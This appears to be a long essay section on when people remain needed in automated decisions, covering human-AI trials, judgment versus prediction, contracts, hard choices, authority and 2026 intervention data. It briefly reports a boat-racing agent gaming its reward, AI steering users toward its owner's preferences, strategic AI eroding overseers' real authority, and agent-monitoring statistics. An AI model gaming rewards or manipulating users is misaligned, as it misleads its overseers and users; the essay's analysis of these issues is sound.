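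The model was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The program could not identify those questions, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In a further test on the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Their lead over the model was less than one question out of 122, and it came mostly from people adopting the model's correct suggestions. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini was well behind the best models when the study appeared, so people might contribute more if they were specialists, or less if the model were newer.

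Experts do not always do better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model to help them diagnose written cases. The physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it.

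*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026) describes this as the first randomized field trial of such assessments in judicial decisions. The trial tested older AI, and the judge may have had information about the accused that the algorithms lacked.

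### Advantages that could disappear

A person's advantage in information lasts only until someone gives the machine the same information. Engineers could send the farmer's call straight to an AI system that updates the overflow estimate, or install sensors on the slope. This may cost too much for a rare event, and some people will tell a neighbour things they would not tell a machine. Both are good reasons to keep an operator at a particular dam, but they depend on prices and habits.

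The difference between a person's errors and a machine's can also disappear when developers train the machine on the cases that people corrected. A second machine could also do the checking, since it may make different mistakes from the first. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from one company to audit agents built on another company's models, and it agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions about which abstracts to include. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. If the available machines tend to make the same mistakes, a person can remain useful as a checker.

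People can lose this advantage even if the machine never changes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists falling vigilance after a run of accurate outputs as one way adding a person can go wrong. An operator who has watched the controller make a thousand good decisions may approve the next one without looking, and will then repeat any mistake the machine has made.

Residents have a stake in how a floodgate is operated because a flood would reach their homes. This remains true however good the automated controller becomes, and whether or not a resident operates the gate. Their stake gives them a reason to want a say in what the controller protects, but it does not make them better at choosing when to open the gate.

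## Who sets what counts as a good outcome

Sharing donated livers across a whole country helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used United States records to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. For each policy, the researchers recorded the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distance that organs travelled. They could reject any policy that did worse than another on some measures and no better on the rest. Choosing among the remaining policies meant accepting a worse result on one measure for a better result on another, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

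Suppose a perfect simulation showed that one policy would lead to exactly 1,000 deaths next year with large differences between regions, and another to 1,010 deaths with almost no regional differences. Even with nothing left to predict, people could still disagree about whether equal access is worth ten lives. The argument from choice (premises 4 to 6) therefore doesn't depend on irreducibility, as in Wolfram's own example of a collective choice.

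Premise 4, that nobody can derive a right answer, depends on ethics instead. Wang points out that a few moral theories do supply one. Pure utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, could in principle calculate which policy is best. So could people who rank their principles strictly and consult a lower one only when the higher ones are tied. But most people hold several values and have no exact way to weigh them against each other, so they can't always work out what to do, even with perfect figures. Someone or something then has to decide how much each value counts. It is less clear why that decision must come from outside the automated system (premise 5) or from a person (premise 6).

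### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides decision-making into prediction and judgment. Prediction is estimating which state of the world holds or will hold, and judgment is working out what each action is worth in each state. For example, a bank may predict that a card payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. To decide whether to block it, the bank must also judge how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a theft.

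In their model, a decision-maker chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives the same known reward. The risky action gives a larger reward than the safe one in some states and a smaller reward in others, and the decision-maker has to use judgment to find out which.

Suppose a safe action yields 5, while a risky action yields 10 in one of two equally likely states and 0 in the other, but nobody knows which state is the good one. Someone with only perfect prediction learns which state holds, but that state is as likely to be bad as good, so the risky action still yields 5 on average. Someone with only perfect judgment learns which state is the good one, but it occurs only half the time, so the average is again 5. Someone with both takes the risky action when it will yield 10 and the safe action otherwise, for an average of 7.5.

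This example is slightly simpler than the published model, where the payoffs in the two states are independent, so the risky action can be good in both states or in neither.

| What the decision-maker has | Average if exactly one state is good | Average if each state has an even chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction only | 5 | 5 |
| Judgment only | 5 | 6.25 |
| Both | 7.5 | 7.5 |

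Judgment alone is worth more in the last column because, a quarter of the time, the decision-maker learns that the risky action yields 10 in both states and so no longer needs a prediction.

Judgment also takes time. Suppose the decision-maker knows the state, has a chance λ of working out the payoff in each month of thinking, and loses a tenth of the payoff's value with every month of delay. The average value of thinking it through is 7.5 × λ / (1 − 0.9(1 − λ)). If λ is one half, this is about 6.8, more than the 5 available at once from the safe action. If λ is one tenth, it is about 3.9, and the decision-maker should take the safe action immediately. Thinking is worthwhile when λ is more than one sixth. Prediction saves some of this time because someone who already knows which state holds doesn't have to think about the others.

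Agrawal and colleagues say it is "not at all obvious" that people will keep the most complex decisions for longest. They consider a world with very many possible states. In the most common states, people already know the best action, so they can program a machine to take it. Some less common states are still predictable, and it is worth having a person work out what to do when one of them occurs. Predictions are too coarse to distinguish the remaining states, so judgment isn't worth the effort there. The best policy in those states is a default, such as the safe action, which a machine can also apply.

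Suppose these groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of cases, and the values above for a month's chance of one half apply. In the middle group, a person raises the average payoff from 5 to about 6.8, which adds about 0.45 per decision when averaged over all cases. If the world becomes more complex and the middle group shrinks to 10% of cases, the person adds only about 0.18. Better prediction enlarges the middle group, because it lets people recognise more states and think about what to do in them. But developers can study those judgments and program the answers, which moves states into the first group.

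This counts against Wolfram's argument from surprise, because the model leaves the least predictable situations to a default. But the result depends on having a safe action whose payoff is known in every state, and there may be no such action when a dam is cracking, as in the reservoir example.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume, without showing it in their model, that only people can supply the judgment. Their reason, given in a footnote, is that AI had no way at the time to work out what people value, apart from some rudimentary experiments. The person who supplies the judgment can be someone other than the one who used to make the prediction. For example, a machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Someone still has to weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer, but they leave open whether that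 should be a radiologist, someone later in the chain of decisions or a member of a new profession.

### Gaps in contracts and instructions

People who try to write down the value of every action in advance have the same problem as people who write contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

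A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. People can rarely write one because they don't think of every situation, planning for unlikely ones takes too much effort, or a court could not check whether some had occurred. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Irreducibility makes it harder to foresee situations, but most of these reasons would apply in a predictable world too. Agrawal and colleagues think that better prediction may make contracts less incomplete, because planning for a situation is more worthwhile when the parties will be able to recognise it.

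When a contract or set of rules doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what to do. The right to make that decision is called a residual control right. In the theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1986, it belongs to the owner of the asset. Suppose a firm rents a warehouse under a lease that doesn't mention the roof, and an energy company offers to put solar panels there. Under this theory, the owner decides. The firm may have much better forecasts of electricity prices, but it would still have to buy the right to use the roof. Courts and legislators can also limit what an owner does or give the decision to someone else. The right therefore depends on ownership and law, and being better at computation doesn't confer it.

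Economists have also asked who should own an asset. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. If a manager's decisions matter much more than the owner's, it may be best to sell the manager the firm. A purely economic argument could likewise support giving an AI system control if its decisions mattered most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret "selling the firm" to an AI more cautiously, as giving it a fuller account of what people value. For example, developers might reward a photo-tagging system for the whole network's success as well as for correct tags, so that it would count offending users as a cost.

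Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's results. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps between what is rewarded and what is intended are largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends their argument to language models, where complex human values are also hard to translate into a reward.

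A gap in a system's stated goal does not always require a person to step in. Suppose a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that other people would object to the damage and might demand payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need a way to consult social norms like these. They don't think designers could install a complete set beforehand, because the right action varies with the circumstances. For example, breaking the vase may not matter if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need urgently.

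A machine that was good at consulting outside norms would fill many gaps by itself, as the worker does. Language models have probably improved a lot at this since 2018, because their training text includes a lot about what people find acceptable. People would still influence these decisions through the laws and customs they make, but nobody would need to be present when the robot reached the vase.

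### Learning what people want from what they choose

Machines can also work out what people value from their past choices. Suppose a commuter pays £6 extra for a train that saves 20 minutes, but on another day refuses to pay £12 extra for the same saving. If every minute is worth the same to the commuter, that value is between 30p and 60p. A program can infer that the commuter would pay £10 to save 40 minutes, since that costs only 25p a minute, even if the commuter has never faced that choice. The two past choices don't show whether the commuter would pay £9 to save 20 minutes, but the program could display that question for the commuter to answer.

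Preference learning does this with more data and allows for inconsistent choices. In a common version, a program gives each option a score, and the chance that someone will choose option A over option B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, while a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring option about 88%. The program adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices, then uses the features of those options to score new ones. Developers of language models apply this method to people's comparisons between answers. Wolfram's idea of training an AI on 25 years of his own email relies on similar inference.

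The program estimates what an action is worth to someone, which is judgment in the economists' sense. The assumption that only people can supply judgment is therefore too strong, at least for choices that resemble earlier ones.

But the program can learn little from the commuter's train journeys about a choice they have never faced before, such as whether to move abroad to care for a parent. A language model could do better by using what the commuter has written or what other people did in similar situations, but the commuter may never have written about this choice, and different people choose differently. The commuter's values can also change. After having a child, they might pay £12 to be home 20 minutes earlier, and a program trained on last year's journeys would underestimate the value of that time until it had data on some new choices.

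A further difficulty, according to Wang, is that a program can't tell from a choice alone whether it reveals a lasting value. In his example, someone books a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, instead of one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, had no preference and picked it arbitrarily, or had none at first and formed one by thinking about it. The booking is the same in each case. Researchers could ask people which description fits, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell having no preference from being unsure. He also thinks that relying on a few experts who can would be undemocratic.

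A defender of automation can reply that people have the same problems. A commuter who has never thought about moving abroad has no stored answer either, and may later regret the choice. A program might even predict better than the commuter which option they would be happier with in ten years. The commuter's answer still has a different status, because it is their own decision about their life. If the program chooses differently, it overrules them, even if they later decide that it was right.

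### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should leave some choices to people. She calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, gives the example of choosing between careers as a commercial lawyer and a philosopher. If the two careers were equally good for someone, an extra £100 a year for lawyers would make law better. But someone torn between them would probably still be torn, which suggests that the careers were not equally good.

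Chang thinks this affects how a chooser may decide. If someone doesn't know enough to tell which option is better, or the options are impossible to compare, nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin. In hard choices, where the options are on a par, she says this never makes a coin flip permissible. In a 2024 talk, reported in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she said present AI systems always rate an option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She proposed adding a fourth result, for which the machine would hand the decision to a person.

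Wang agrees that people can do something in these cases that present machines can't. He gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Knowing exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer might not have made the choice easier. But by deliberating, he could have come to prefer one option and changed what mattered most to him. According to Wang, no known AI system can revise its own objectives in a comparable way. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

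He also explains why most AI systems would not detect hard choices. Many combine all their objectives into a single score, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on all counts, but the choice between two listed options can be obvious as well as hard. For example, the list could include a route that saves a minute but endangers a pedestrian, along with a slower, safer route.

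Wang suggests using several scoring rules, each with different but reasonable weights. The machine chooses an option if all the rules favour it, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. For example, Lisbon might score 8 out of 10 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A small discount then raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.2.

| Weight on cost | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon with discount |
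|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.80 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| 60% | 6.20 | 6.80 | 6.92 |

A machine that used only the 50% rule would rate the cities equal, so the small discount would settle the choice. If it used all three rules, they would still rank the cities differently after the discount, much as a person torn between the cities might still be undecided. Wang has not tested this design, and someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the designers removed the 40% rule, both remaining rules would favour Lisbon after the discount, and the machine would no longer treat the choice as hard.

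A machine that can identify hard choices should not necessarily stop and ask a person every time. Wang points out that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without requiring them to recognise hard choices. A self-driving car might face many such choices on one journey, and returning control to the driver each time would be dangerous. As alternatives, he considers letting the machine pick arbitrarily or building one that can resolve hard choices by changing its own objectives.

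Picking at random is a good answer to Chang in many cases. If neither option is better, a random pick can't select the worse one. Chang's claim also concerns only how the options relate to each other, and she treats saving time as a separate kind of reason. Someone could therefore accept her claim and still let a car pick at random when stopping would be dangerous. Wang thinks a random pick is entirely appropriate for Lisbon or Barcelona, though it often seems unfitting for a choice like the student's.

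A person could also give the machine a standard for these cases in advance, such as "when the rules disagree, take the cheaper option". The machine would then never need to stop. A machine with goals of its own could form a preference where it had none. Wang doesn't say whether people should build such a machine, but he warns that it might change its objectives in ways people did not want. He adds that people may want to keep some trade-offs between values for themselves, whatever machines can do.

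These replies leave Chang with a good case for choices that shape a person's own life. If a machine flipped a coin to decide someone's career, they could end up with a good career but would have lost the chance to decide what kind of life to commit to. The case is weaker for routine decisions and for decisions that affect many people. Asking a hospital's computer operator to choose between the liver policies would involve a person, but probably not one the patients had authorised. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies Chang's idea to groups and treats hard choices as political, because the people affected have different interests and unequal power.

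### Objectives that people form by taking part

In the cases discussed so far, the standard for a good outcome existed before the work began, or someone set it at the decision point. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that some standards take shape only during the work. They accept that better AI could remove the need for people to make up for its weaknesses, and that people may want to take part because they will learn from the work or be held responsible for it. But they think standards that form during the work give a third reason to involve people, which would remain even if AI were extremely capable and people did not value taking part for its own sake.

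In Fourati and colleagues' main example, someone asks an AI system for an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter image changes the product, and asking for several rough versions first changes how the system produces it. But after seeing some images, the user realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. This changes the target, their term for the standard for success.

They call this target emergence and describe three forms of it. A target is revealed when the user already had it but couldn't express it, and refined when a vague aim becomes more specific. A target is constituted when the interaction creates or replaces the standard, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist look sees some drafts and decides that accessibility matters more. They write the next target as Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ), which means it depends on the whole history of the interaction and may not be recoverable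 from the first request. They don't claim this happens in every task. Someone who wants an AI system to transcribe a recording or format references usually has a clear target already.

One objection is that a better AI could predict the café from the start. Fourati and colleagues reply that predicting a series of changes is difficult because errors build up. For example, if a system had an independent 95% chance of predicting each change correctly, its chance of predicting 20 in a row would be about 36%. But the system doesn't need to predict every change, since people often reach similar preferences through different series of changes.

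In their better reply, Fourati and colleagues grant that the system might predict the final target perfectly. If it produced the café immediately, the user might reject it because they had not yet made the comparisons that would have led them to want it. The system could add a persuasive explanation, but Fourati and colleagues say that this would be a compressed form of the longer interaction, and that the user would still have taken part in forming the target.

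This resembles Wolfram's claim that people have to go through the steps of history, and it is a better argument for participation than unpredictability is. Even a perfect forecast that someone will agree to something tomorrow does not mean they have agreed to it today. But the reply leaves people only a very small role. If reading one message and accepting its conclusion is enough, a machine could do nearly all the work of setting the target.

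Fourati and colleagues also limit the argument to targets grounded in a person's continuing evaluation of the work, so it isn't surprising that such targets require a person. The equation itself doesn't require one. An AI system could revise its own aims after examining its drafts, or two systems could revise their aims together. A machine could also pick one of the coffee shop images at random, or apply a standard the user had set for an earlier project. The user might dislike the result, but the machine would have settled the decision point. To show that the machine had done something wrong, one would need a reason why the user's standard should count, and the fact that standards sometimes change isn't such a reason.

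The theory hasn't been tested. Fourati and colleagues suggest testing it by watching experts develop a chart with an AI assistant. If experts who start with similar aims see different drafts and end up with different standards, that would be some evidence that working with the assistant shapes their standards. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary changes of mind could produce similar results. They also warn that an AI system could steer people towards options that suit its owner, and that people might later mistake the owner's preferences for their own. Taking part therefore doesn't guarantee that people control the standard. They also need to be able to notice the system's influence, question it and go back to earlier alternatives.

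### Making a choice and having the authority to make it

Having authority over a choice means having the right to select the action, delegate the selection or overrule it. A patient with an ordinary understanding of medicine can refuse an operation that an excellent surgeon recommends. The decision belongs to the patient, although the surgeon may be better at predicting what will happen and perhaps even whether the patient will be glad of it later.

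The same distinction applies to the ways in which a machine could settle a choice when its standard doesn't select an action.

| What the machine does | Who or what selects the action | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | A person | That person, if the law or the owner gives them the right |
| Picks by lot | The lot | Whoever allowed the machine to use a lot |
| Applies a standard that someone set earlier | The machine | Whoever may change the standard |
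| Forms goals of its own | The machine | Whoever may overrule the machine, or nobody if no one gave it the right |

Premise 5 is therefore false if it means that only something outside the machine can make the choice. It is more plausible as a claim about authority, because being able to apply a formula does not give a machine the right to decide between equal access and ten lives. But it lacks that right because people have not granted it, and they could. Legislators already let companies own property and sign contracts, and could decide to give AI systems similar rights. People have good reasons to be cautious, since they have to live with the results.

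People can also lose authority in practice without any change in the law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to put one's preferred choice into effect, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. A hospital board that approves every recommendation because none of its members can assess them has only formal authority over the machine. Giving the board more information would help it exercise its authority, but Aghion and Tirole found that an employee who expects a well-informed superior to overrule them has less reason to investigate the options. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a similar problem could arise with advanced AI systems that pursue goals strategically, although they regard this as speculative.

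Some laws require a person to review certain automated decisions, but this review gives people real authority only if the reviewer understands the choice and can reject the machine's answer. Policymakers choosing among the liver policies would need to see the deaths and regional differences under each one. If they saw only the highest-scoring policy, whoever chose the weights behind the score would already have made most of the decision.

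## How often people are still needed in automated systems

A law can require a person to review a decision that a machine could have made well on its own, so researchers need to know why a person intervened before counting the intervention as evidence for Wolfram's argument. No study appears to have measured how many interventions irreducibility causes. Existing figures cover interventions of every kind, and most come from companies that have a stake in the results.

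### Driverless cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their driverless vehicles, and all seven refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). These staff generally don't steer or brake. A vehicle contacts them when it can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to, and they provide the information it requests or suggest a path. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that meets an unusual road closure.

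In a letter to Markey dated 17 February, Waymo said that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles that made more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds per trip. If each request took 30 seconds, that would be enough for three or four requests per trip. If the agents also spent nine-tenths of their time waiting, it would be enough for about one request every three trips. The staffing figures therefore give an upper limit on the agents' help but do not measure how often the cars need it.

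Waymo argued that little can be learned from the number of requests, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to a raw count, but Senator Edward J. Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would have avoided the problem, and Waymo didn't provide it either. Markey's office has since announced legislation that would include reporting requirements.

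The self-driving car companies say their vehicles stay safe when remote staff don't answer, typically by pulling over. If so, remote staff mostly keep vehicles moving and rarely prevent collisions. Remote staff can also make things worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

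### AI agents in research and paid work

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of automation in its own research as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed. At AL0, the lowest level, AI takes no part in the work. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

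Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work had reached AL5. So people had at least a supervising role in everything the index covered. The index doesn't show how often the supervisors changed anything.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the tasks were. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the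 risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, comes closer to measuring an intervention rate. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks and those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Agents might have succeeded without some of the interventions, so the share of tasks that needed a person could be lower.

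Outside the AI companies, the Center for AI Safety measures how often agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared. A client who wanted professional quality would still have needed a person for about five projects in six. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

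A low rate of human review may reflect how much people have time to read rather than how often they are needed. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second program flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or one in 2,000. If Anthropic doubled the number of reviewers, the share that people saw could double even if the agents behaved the same way.

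### Why people step in

One way to find out why a person had to intervene is to ask what would have made the intervention unnecessary. The table applies this test to a hypothetical insurer whose program handles 10,000 claims a month and passes 600 of them to staff.

| Cause | Example | Claims | What would remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | The program can't assess damage that an adjuster can see in the same photograph | 250 | A better program |
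| Missing information | Someone has to phone the garage about an earlier repair | 200 | Access to the garage's records |
| Legal requirement | A customer uses a legal right to have a person review a refusal | 120 | A change in the law |
| Choice of values | A customer claimed late after a death in the family, and the policy leaves the decision open | 25 | A standing rule about late claims, which someone would have to set |
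| Event nobody foresaw | A faulty software update locks drivers out of their cars, and no policy covers it | 5 | A new rule, once the first cases have appeared |

The insurer's intervention rate is 6%. If a better program and access to garage records removed half of the interventions in the first two groups, the rate would fall to 3.75%. This large improvement would not affect Wolfram's argument, which concerns the last two groups. Those groups make up only 30 of the 600 interventions, but they could matter more than the rest because the decision about the software update might apply to thousands of drivers.

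None of the real figures above are broken down by cause of intervention, so nobody can calculate the corresponding shares for Waymo, Anthropic or OpenAI. Missing capability clearly explains many cases, including most of the unsuccessful freelance projects. In an outside review of Anthropic's progress published in November, the research group METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

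Automated vehicles need some of their remote help because they lack information. For instance, Waymo's human agents check whether a car is clean or whether someone is still inside. With better sensors, the cars could check these things without a person. Automation has reduced the need for human help at OpenAI, where researchers used to ask other teams for technical support in an internal channel. Traffic in that channel has fallen as coding agents have become good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

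OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. High-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, since a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out. It is unclear whether people make these research decisions because machines can't or because the company wants people to. OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by 2028, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

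Some human work doesn't fit any of the five causes, because it continues only until an organisation changes its habits. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which gained them little. It took about 40 years to redesign factories around electricity. An insurer may likewise keep sending claims to staff for years after a program could handle them.

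Irreducibility doesn't have its own row in the table because it could contribute to several of the others. To attribute an intervention to irreducibility, a researcher would have to show that the right action depended on something no shortcut could have predicted, and that the person still did better than the machine. This is extremely hard to prove for any working system, which may be why nobody has published a figure for how often such interventions occur.

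### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

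An applicant can use this right even if the machine was correct, so a bank whose program never made a mistake would still need someone to answer requests. The number of interventions under Article 22 therefore depends partly on how many people know about the right and use it.

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many of those used to select job applicants. When the relevant rules take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. But if a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces,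 at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Legislators could want these protections even for a machine that was easy to predict, because people may want an explanation or someone to hold responsible. So neither article is evidence that irreducibility creates a need for people.

How much a legally required person contributes depends on what the system lets them do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these arrangements by treating the person as an oracle, the theory of computation's term for an outside source that a program can consult. They call a question to the person "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, not counting the option of stopping the machine.

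In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only let the machine continue or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person answers one real question after the machine has done its work, and the machine outputs that answer. In an involved interaction, the person answers several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance, and the machine continues computing between them. For example, a route planner could show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or take the driver's input throughout on when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid.

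The difference between the last two is partly practical. Twenty yes-or-no questions can have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. In theory, the planner could replace the questions with one list of about a million routes at the end, but no driver could use a list that long.

This classification shows why a count of human approvals can mislead. Suppose a bank reports that an employee approved all 10,000 of its automated loan decisions. If the employee could only approve or halt each one, the human involvement rate was 100%, but the employee changed none of the results. It would be more useful to report how many results the employee changed and how many of those changes were improvements.

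Chiodo and colleagues argue that Articles 22 and 14 are too simple because they don't distinguish between these arrangements. Article 14 does seem to require more than a stop button, since overseers must be able to reverse the output. But someone who has that power may lack the time, training or confidence to use it. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that such a person can be blamed for a faulty machine, which then stays in use.

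They favour involved interactions, which give people the most influence and reveal more of how the machine reached its result. But responsibility becomes harder to assign when a person and a machine have passed the work back and forth many times. They also base their case on safety and control, and the experiments on combining people with AI showed that more involvement doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate.

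### Wolfram's examples in 2026

Wolfram used computer security as an example of new work that automation creates for people. By 2026, AI systems were doing a lot of this work. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is a leader in cybersecurity and scored perfectly on the ExploitBench benchmark, but that score doesn't show how much of the world's security work the model does. Anthropic's monitoring is better evidence of a change in who does the work, because software checks the agents' actions and people see about 50 cases a week.

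People still directed some of the most advanced security research. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic spent $100,000 on computation while its model Claude Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in cryptography. An instruction in one prompt to look for hard findings and ignore easy ones included the word "again", so someone had apparently decided that the model's earlier results weren't interesting enough.

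The security example therefore supports only part of Wolfram's argument. Networks of computers and AI agents created new problems, as he expected, but a person doesn't have to handle every new problem. Machines can take over most of the work while people choose the aims and review a few serious cases.

He thinks great mathematics is defined mainly by its questions, so his example from pure mathematics is about aims. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that employees made this selection.

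OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who chose the 4,000 problems, or how, and it didn't publish the prompts. Mathematicians certainly posed some of the problems, even if a program picked them out of the literature. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a much clearer process for a separate collection of unsolved problems for AI, in which working mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board checked that they were interesting enough.

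People may have had little to do between choosing the questions and receiving the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the usual procedure, a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, and adds that a person edited the first for readability. OpenAI had described more human help in an earlier set of attempts on research problems. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for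 some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

Checking the results takes more work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable version. For the rest, someone has to verify the argument. Even a computer-checked proof does not show whether the result is new or important.

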